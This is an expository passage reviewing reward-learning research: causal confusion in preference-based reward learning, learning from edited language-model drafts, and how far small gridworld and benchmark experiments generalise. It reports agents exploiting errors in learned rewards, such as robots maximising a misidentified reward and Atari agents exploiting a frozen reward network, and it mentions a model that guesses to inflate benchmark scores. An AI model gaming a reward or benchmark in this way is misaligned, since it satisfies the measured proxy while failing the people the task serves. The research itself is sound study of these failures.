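A neural network can avoid the problem of a missing feature, but it may learn the wrong feature. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this second problem in learning from comparisons. Causal confusion means relying on something that accompanies good behaviour in the data but doesn't make it good.

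They simulated an arm reaching for a target, a robot feeding a person with a spoon and a robot scratching an itch. To produce varied behaviour, they took a trained expert and replaced some of its actions with random ones. An error-free program compared every pair among 324 trajectories, which gave 52,326 answers. The learned rewards predicted new comparisons of the same sort very accurately, but agents trained on them did badly:

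| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the bad agent scored higher on the learned reward than the agent trained on the true reward did. The fault was therefore in the learned reward, not the training algorithm.

The feeding robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. A simplified version has one number, x, for how many centimetres the spoon is in front of the mouth. The true reward is −|x|, so it is highest at the mouth. Another reward, −x, is the same everywhere in front of the face:

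| Position of the spoon | True reward, −\|x\| | Learned reward, −x |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | −30 | −30 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | 20 |

If every trajectory stays in front of the face, no number of comparisons can distinguish the two rewards. In the experiment, most trajectories approached from the front, and the network learned something close to the second reward. In the simplified case, one comparison between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head would distinguish them.

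As on Branching, Larian and colleagues' proofs about unlimited comparisons don't apply, because the answers cover only 324 trajectories, all derived from one expert. On the feeding task, success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set. On the scratching task, success never exceeded about 1%.

Demonstrations wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. A demonstration that ends at the mouth is evidence against going behind the head only if the learner considers going there as an alternative. Random behaviour and slightly distorted copies of the demonstration might not include that alternative.

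#### Irrelevant, hidden and complex features

The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the data. Removing joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved its behavior. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help the feeding robot, whose mistake involved a relevant one, the distance to the mouth.

When Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the reward network, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth while spilling the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited observations, so the hidden information mattered for learning the reward, even though the agent could do the task without it.

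On the scratching task, the network had all the necessary information but failed to learn that a scratch requires contact with the right spot, movement and limited force all at once. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input showing whether the robot had just scratched. Grid experiments often start with inputs of this kind, such as whether the agent is on a rug.

Even rare teacher errors did a lot of harm. In one test, a teacher with β = 1 answered fewer than 3% of comparisons incorrectly, yet the resulting agents were much worse, and collecting more answers of the same quality seemed to make them even worse.

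On HalfCheetah, however, the learned reward ranked the agents correctly once there were enough comparisons. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues also got their best ensemble result on HalfCheetah, so HalfCheetah may not be a good guide to harder tasks.

#### Does continued feedback repair the reward?

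A natural remedy is to keep asking for comparisons as the agent's behaviour changes, which seemed to work in Atari. When Ibarz and colleagues trained a new agent on a successful reward network that they had frozen, the agent exploited errors in the reward in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. With continued feedback, they saw no lasting exploitation, because the teacher could mark the bad behaviour as worse once it appeared.

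In a similar test, Tien and colleagues took ten new trajectories from the agent, added comparisons, retrained the reward and the agent, and repeated this 50 times. Performance stayed poor. They describe the test as preliminary, and it used different tasks and algorithms, so it doesn't refute the Atari result, but it does show that fresh comparisons are not always enough. This difficulty can go unnoticed in a grid with an exact learner, where a new answer immediately removes every reward that contradicts it, whereas a network may keep most of what it has learned.

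### Edits to language-model drafts

Misra and colleagues found that neither treating an edited draft as a demonstration nor treating it as a comparison was always better. They also tested a learner that used the same edits both ways, so it received no extra feedback.

Adding the two training objectives together worked very well on summaries. A simulated user who fixed everything they disliked had to edit the results by 0.21 of their length when the training edits were thorough and 0.36 when they were partial, compared with 0.54 and 0.83 for the best single objective. On emails, the combination did about as well as comparisons alone after thorough edits (0.34) but worse after partial ones (0.49 against 0.34).

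A second method trained separate models, then learned which to use from how much the user edited each model's drafts. It wasn't the best method in any of the four tests, but its largest gap from the best was 0.16, compared with 0.58 for demonstrations alone and 0.87 for comparisons alone. Combining readings therefore helps partly by protecting against choosing the wrong one, which is useful when a developer doesn't know how thoroughly people edit.

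The algorithm may explain some of these differences. Models trained on comparisons, alone or with other feedback, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut the repetition from their outputs. The poor result for comparisons on summaries could reflect this instability as well as the information in the edits. The model also had only 8 billion parameters.

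*HelpSteer3* (2025) used part of its data to train a model to prefer good human edits to unsatisfactory ones, such as edits that ignored the written feedback on a response or left the response unchanged. Comparing two edits can show which changes were useful, while comparing an edit with the original draft shows only that the changes helped overall.

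## Arguments about what small environments can show

A result from a single grid can refute a universal claim or prove that a failure is possible, and a controlled change to a grid can identify a cause. Showing that one method is generally better than another, or by how much, also requires assumptions about the settings where people will use the methods.

### Counterexamples, possible failures and causes

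A small environment can refute a claim about all tasks. In the rug room, the best comparison is slightly more informative than a demonstration when the teacher is nearly random. Demonstrations therefore don't always carry more information than comparisons, even though a demonstrator chooses among more options. The room has only four trajectories, but a claim about all tasks still covers it. A researcher could avoid the counterexample by limiting the claim to realistic tasks with competent teachers, but would then have to say which tasks and teachers count.

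One example that meets the stated conditions is enough to prove that a failure is possible. In the three-cell corridor, a learned reward with a low EPIC distance led to high regret. This case gives no evidence about how often such rewards arise in practice, because its numbers were chosen to produce the failure.

Finding the cause of a failure requires changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. On RiskyPath, two versions of an algorithm learned from the same expert and only one did badly, so the fault lay in the algorithm. This finding applies to a larger task only if the same cause is present there and matters. For example, an algorithm that mishandles chance does no harm in a task where every move succeeds.

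Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call such experiments "scientific testing", as opposed to benchmarking, which ranks algorithms by performance. They surveyed 144 papers on reinforcement learning from a major 2022 conference and found benchmarking in 91% and scientific testing in 35%. In their own example, they used a four-room grid to test whether exploration methods improve an agent's behaviour everywhere or only in the cells it often visits. Agents that sometimes restarted from rarely visited cells learned to behave well over more of the grid. No agent came close to the best behaviour everywhere, which raised a new question that ranking the methods by score would not have raised.

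### How something could happen and how it does

*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016), a philosophy of science paper, makes a similar distinction about toy models, which are very simple and deliberately unrealistic. It separates explanations of how something actually happens from those of how it could happen. One of its examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two groups of agents start at random places on a grid, and an agent moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours belong to its own group. After a few rounds, the groups live apart. The model shows that segregation can arise without strong prejudice, but it can't establish that segregation arose this way in Chicago, where income and other factors it leaves out may have mattered.

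A toy model can explain how something actually happens if a well-confirmed theory justifies its simplifications. A model of the solar system with only the Sun and one planet is false, but a physicist can use Newtonian mechanics to add the other planets and improve the prediction. Schelling's model of segregation has no such theory to justify its simplifications.

The distinction is useful in reward learning, although Reutlinger and colleagues don't discuss that field. A gridworld experiment runs a real algorithm on a simplified task, usually with a simplified teacher. For some faults in the algorithm, mathematics supports the result, as Newton's theory supports a simple model of the planets. For example, one version of GAIL favours long episodes because its reward formula is never negative, and the formula is the same for a simulated robot as for a corridor. No comparably well-confirmed theory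 describes how people give feedback. When a simulated teacher makes comparisons look more informative than demonstrations, the result explains how that could happen, but whether it happens with people depends on how closely they resemble the simulated teacher.

Explanations of what could happen can also lead to better models. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a model of incomes in which pairs of agents pool their money and split it at random. It led to a version in which agents save part of their money, and that version fits income data better. But added realism can make a model harder to understand. Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that researchers can fully grasp a simulation of unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents, each with characteristics based on demographic data.

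### What a ranking has to assume

An experimenter first has to establish that the difference between two methods on the small task is not due to chance. Suppose one method succeeds in 60% of runs and another in 50%. If the experimenter runs each ten times, the worse method will come out ahead about 25% of the time. With 100 runs each, this falls to about 7%.

Jordan and colleagues tested how many runs are needed to compare algorithms reliably on 14 classic small tasks. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each task, treated the results as the truth, and checked how well smaller samples recovered it. When all tasks were weighted equally, the usual 95% confidence intervals were reliable only with more than about 100 runs per algorithm and task. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs, while highly cited papers often use one to five.

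For a difference between methods to carry over from a toy environment, its cause must also be present in the target setting. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studied which rewards a learner should ask about when it can see only a few. Asking about rewards along a good path worked well when moves were reliable and rewards were frequent, but covering more of the states was better when moves involved chance or rewards were rare. An experimenter who tested only on grids with reliable moves could recommend the wrong method for a task that involves chance.

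A ranking of methods also has to hold for the amount of data available in the target setting. Korkmaz (2026) argues in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* that many researchers have ignored this. These researchers developed algorithms for learning Atari games from little data and compared them with the algorithm that did best with plentiful data, assuming it would also be the strongest competitor when data was scarce.

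Korkmaz's theorem shows how the order can reverse. Ignoring constants, the worst-case reward lost over K episodes of learning grows as

d√K + √d·I·K

where d is the number of features in the learner's model and I is the model's unavoidable error. Suppose a small model has d = 25 and I = 0.1, and a large one has d = 100 and I = 0.001:

| Episodes | Loss with the small model | Loss with the large model |
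|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,500 | 10,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 525,000 | 110,000 |

The small model does better at first because it has less to learn, but its errors never go away. The theorem compares worst cases, so it proves that a reversal is possible. It doesn't support Korkmaz's stronger statement that results with plenty of data give no information about results with little data.

Extrapolating a numerical effect to larger tasks also requires a rule for how the effect changes with task size. Suppose random search takes 2ᴺ episodes to find the goal on an N×N map and another method takes N². At N = 3, random search is slightly faster, with 8 episodes against 9. At N = 10, the other method is about ten times faster, and at N = 20, about 2,600 times faster. The tenfold advantage measured at N = 10 would therefore be a very poor estimate of the advantage at N = 20.

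A ranking can stay the same across settings even when the measured values change. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language-model agents and estimated three exponents, which describe how quickly performance improves with different kinds of data. The exponents had the same order in all 21 settings, which differed in model, algorithm and type of task, but their values shifted by up to 0.05. A shift of that size could matter for a long-range forecast. If error falls in proportion to D^−α, where D is the amount of data, a thousandfold increase in data divides the error by 12 when α = 0.36 and by 17 when α = 0.41.

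### The case for small environments

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, a set of small experiments for agents that already receive a reward. Each experiment should target one important ability, leave out distractions and finish within 30 minutes on an ordinary processor. It should also come in a range of sizes so that researchers can see how performance changes as the task grows, which partly answers the objection that small tasks show nothing about scale.

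In one experiment, the agent sees a signal of +1 or −1 at the first step and has to repeat it at the last. Two agents without memory failed whenever the task was longer than one step. A third, which had a recurrent neural network, did well on tasks of up to 30 steps but dropped to about chance on longer ones. Training passed error signals back through only 30 steps, which probably explains the cutoff. Changing that limit to see whether the cutoff moves with it would test this directly.

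Another experiment, "deep sea", uses an N×N grid. The agent drops one row per step and has to go right every time to earn a reward of 1, although each move right carries a small penalty. An agent moving at random succeeds about once in 2ᴺ episodes, or once in 10¹⁵ on a 50×50 grid. Of the three agents tested, only Bootstrapped DQN, which Osband and others had designed for efficient exploration, solved large grids.

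Osband and colleagues argue that such tests are valuable even to researchers who care only about large tasks. If a team improves an agent's exploration but the agent's score on a difficult game doesn't change, the new method may not work, or exploration may not have been what held the agent back. A small test can separate these explanations without another run that takes days and costs thousands of dollars. A full bsuite evaluation of one standard agent cost less than $6 in 2019. Freire and colleagues later applied the same unit-test idea to reward learning.

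#### Would small tasks have led to the same conclusions?

In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) checked whether small tasks reproduce a well-known result from large ones. Rainbow is an agent that adds six improvements to DQN, an earlier program that learned to play Atari games. Its developers tested it on 57 games, with five runs of each. Obando-Ceron and Castro estimate that this took 34,200 hours on specialised processors, at about five days per run.

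They repeated the study on four small control tasks, including CartPole and Lunar Lander, and on five miniature Atari games. The slowest run on the control tasks took under two hours on an ordinary processor, while each run on the miniature Atari games took 12 to 14 hours on a graphics processor. As in the original study, they added each improvement to DQN separately and removed them from Rainbow one at a time.

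Combining all the improvements still gave the best agent overall, so the main conclusion held. But one improvement, learning the whole distribution of possible returns instead of the average, did not always help. In contrast to the original findings, adding it to DQN sometimes made the agent worse, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes made the agent better. With a different way of representing the distribution, the new version of Rainbow did worse than the original on the control tasks but better on most of the miniature games, so the ranking changed even among these fairly small tasks.

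Obando-Ceron and Castro knew the Atari result before they began, and they acknowledge that revisiting a finding is easier than discovering it. Their second experiment is stronger evidence because they ran the small tasks first. DQN normally uses the Huber loss, which reduces the influence of large errors, but ordinary squared error worked much better on all the small tasks. They then tested 60 Atari games, where squared error with a newer optimiser, Adam, clearly beat the original combination of Huber loss and an older optimiser. With the older optimiser, however, the Huber loss tended to do better, so the improvement from squared error depended on the choice of optimiser.

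Small tasks also allowed more runs. Ten runs on the control tasks gave inconclusive results, so the researchers increased the number to 100, which would be impractical for most large tasks.

### The case against relying on them

Researchers who design a task can make it suit their own method, even without intending to. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, warns that many recent environments have this problem because researchers built them specifically for reinforcement learning. By contrast, professional designers made the Atari games for people to enjoy. Deep sea carries this risk because Osband also led the work on Bootstrapped DQN, the agent that won. The experiment is still good evidence that ordinary DQN explores poorly there, but weaker evidence that Bootstrapped DQN is better in general.

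Even when researchers use independently designed tasks, they choose which ones to report, and that choice can affect which method looks better. Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games and found that the choice of subset could change which one ranked higher. He objects to treating an overall score as the main result, but he thinks carefully designed small experiments can produce insights that transfer, and cites his earlier work with Obando-Ceron as an example.

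Simple tasks can also hide difficulties that appear only at scale. Osband and colleagues would have missed the third agent's failure if they had stopped their memory test at 30 steps. Average scores can hide the same pattern. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), specialist models had nearly identical averages across five levels of difficulty, but the gap between the best model and the others widened sharply on the harder levels.

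Results on larger benchmarks may not generalize either. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared algorithms on two popular versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. On one version, two algorithms that learn to predict the robot's movements matched or beat a standard algorithm that doesn't. On the other, the standard algorithm did poorly and the other two earned no reward. The second version has an extra joint and a different reward, and its episodes don't end early when the robot falls. Most of the difference in results remained when the first version also ran without early endings. The algorithms therefore ranked differently on two tasks with the same name and almost the same goal, even with 30 runs per algorithm.

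#### When better scores don't predict use

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a benchmark as a proxy that is useful only if it captures enough of the structure of the setting it stands for. Benchmarks failed as a proxy in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), which trained critics, programs that score the work of coding agents. The study measured how often a critic ranked successful work above unsuccessful work, so guessing would score 0.5. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks scored 0.48 at predicting whether developers would accept the code and 0.45 at predicting whether it would remain in use. Critics trained with real-world data scored between 0.64 and 0.69.

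These benchmark tasks were far more realistic than a gridworld, but success meant passing automated tests, which is different from writing code that people keep. Making a task larger therefore doesn't help if its score still measures the wrong thing.

Benchmarks can overestimate a system's abilities. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a medical model that always guesses, which raises its score on multiple-choice questions but makes it worse at supporting clinical decisions. Benchmarks can also underestimate a system's abilities, because finding out the best it can do takes a lot of effort.

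### Practices that strengthen an inference

Random maps reduce the risk that an experimenter has picked a favourable layout. But if moves are reliable on every map, adding more maps won't test what happens when moves involve chance. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises choosing each environment to answer a particular question instead of just adding more. Experimenters can also decide in advance how to select tasks. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a gridworld study of automatically designed rewards, used a rule that excluded tasks that simple baselines solved too easily or never solved. The study also registered its final tests before running them and kept one task for evaluation only.

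That study also retested its three best candidates from each method with fresh random seeds, which guards against choosing a lucky one. If 20 candidates are equally good, their scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an experimenter averages three runs of each, the best average will typically be about 0.11 too high, an error that fresh runs remove.

Experimenters can find where a ranking of methods or feedback types changes by varying their assumptions about the teacher's reliability, the choice set, the number of queries and the rule the teacher uses to judge behaviour. Reporting the point where the ranking reverses is more useful than averaging over all the settings, because readers can then check which side of that point their own case falls on.

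The same approach works for the teacher's time. An experimenter can report how much longer than a comparison a demonstration could take and still be worth choosing, instead of counting every query equally. In the rug room with β = 1, a first demonstration gives more information per minute than the best comparison only if it takes less than about 1.15 times as long. With an error-free teacher, the limit is about 1.66 times. A developer who has timed real teachers could compare those times with these limits.

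Replacing simulated teachers with people tests the part of the experiment with the weakest theory behind it. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) applies a similar standard to robots, where a simulated score can substitute for real performance only once it agrees with real trials. A feedback experiment could first replace the simulated teacher with people on the same grid, then use the simulated teacher on a larger task, and finally use people on the larger task. If the ranking changed, these steps would help show whether the teacher or the task caused the change.

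The strongest test of small experiments is to use them to predict a result at a larger scale before seeing it. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used small training runs on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, to predict the best settings for a run with ten times as much computation. They then searched for the best settings at that scale. On Starpilot, the predicted settings gave an average return of 32.02, compared with 32.3 for the best they found. On Craftax, the figures were 63.46 and 64.76. They then used their scaling rules to plan a run 100 times larger still, which set a record on Craftax.

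Average return was hard to extrapolate because it doesn't rise smoothly as an agent learns, so Zheng and colleagues used Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They compared every pair of agents on the same game levels, counted how often each one earned more, and calculated the ratings from those results. The ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used.

Each prediction was for the same game as the small runs it was based on, so the predictions' success doesn't show that results carry over from one task to another. Even within Craftax, the best model size did not always grow with computation, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment. A similar test for feedback would measure each kind on 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 maps and publish a prediction for 40×40 maps before running them.
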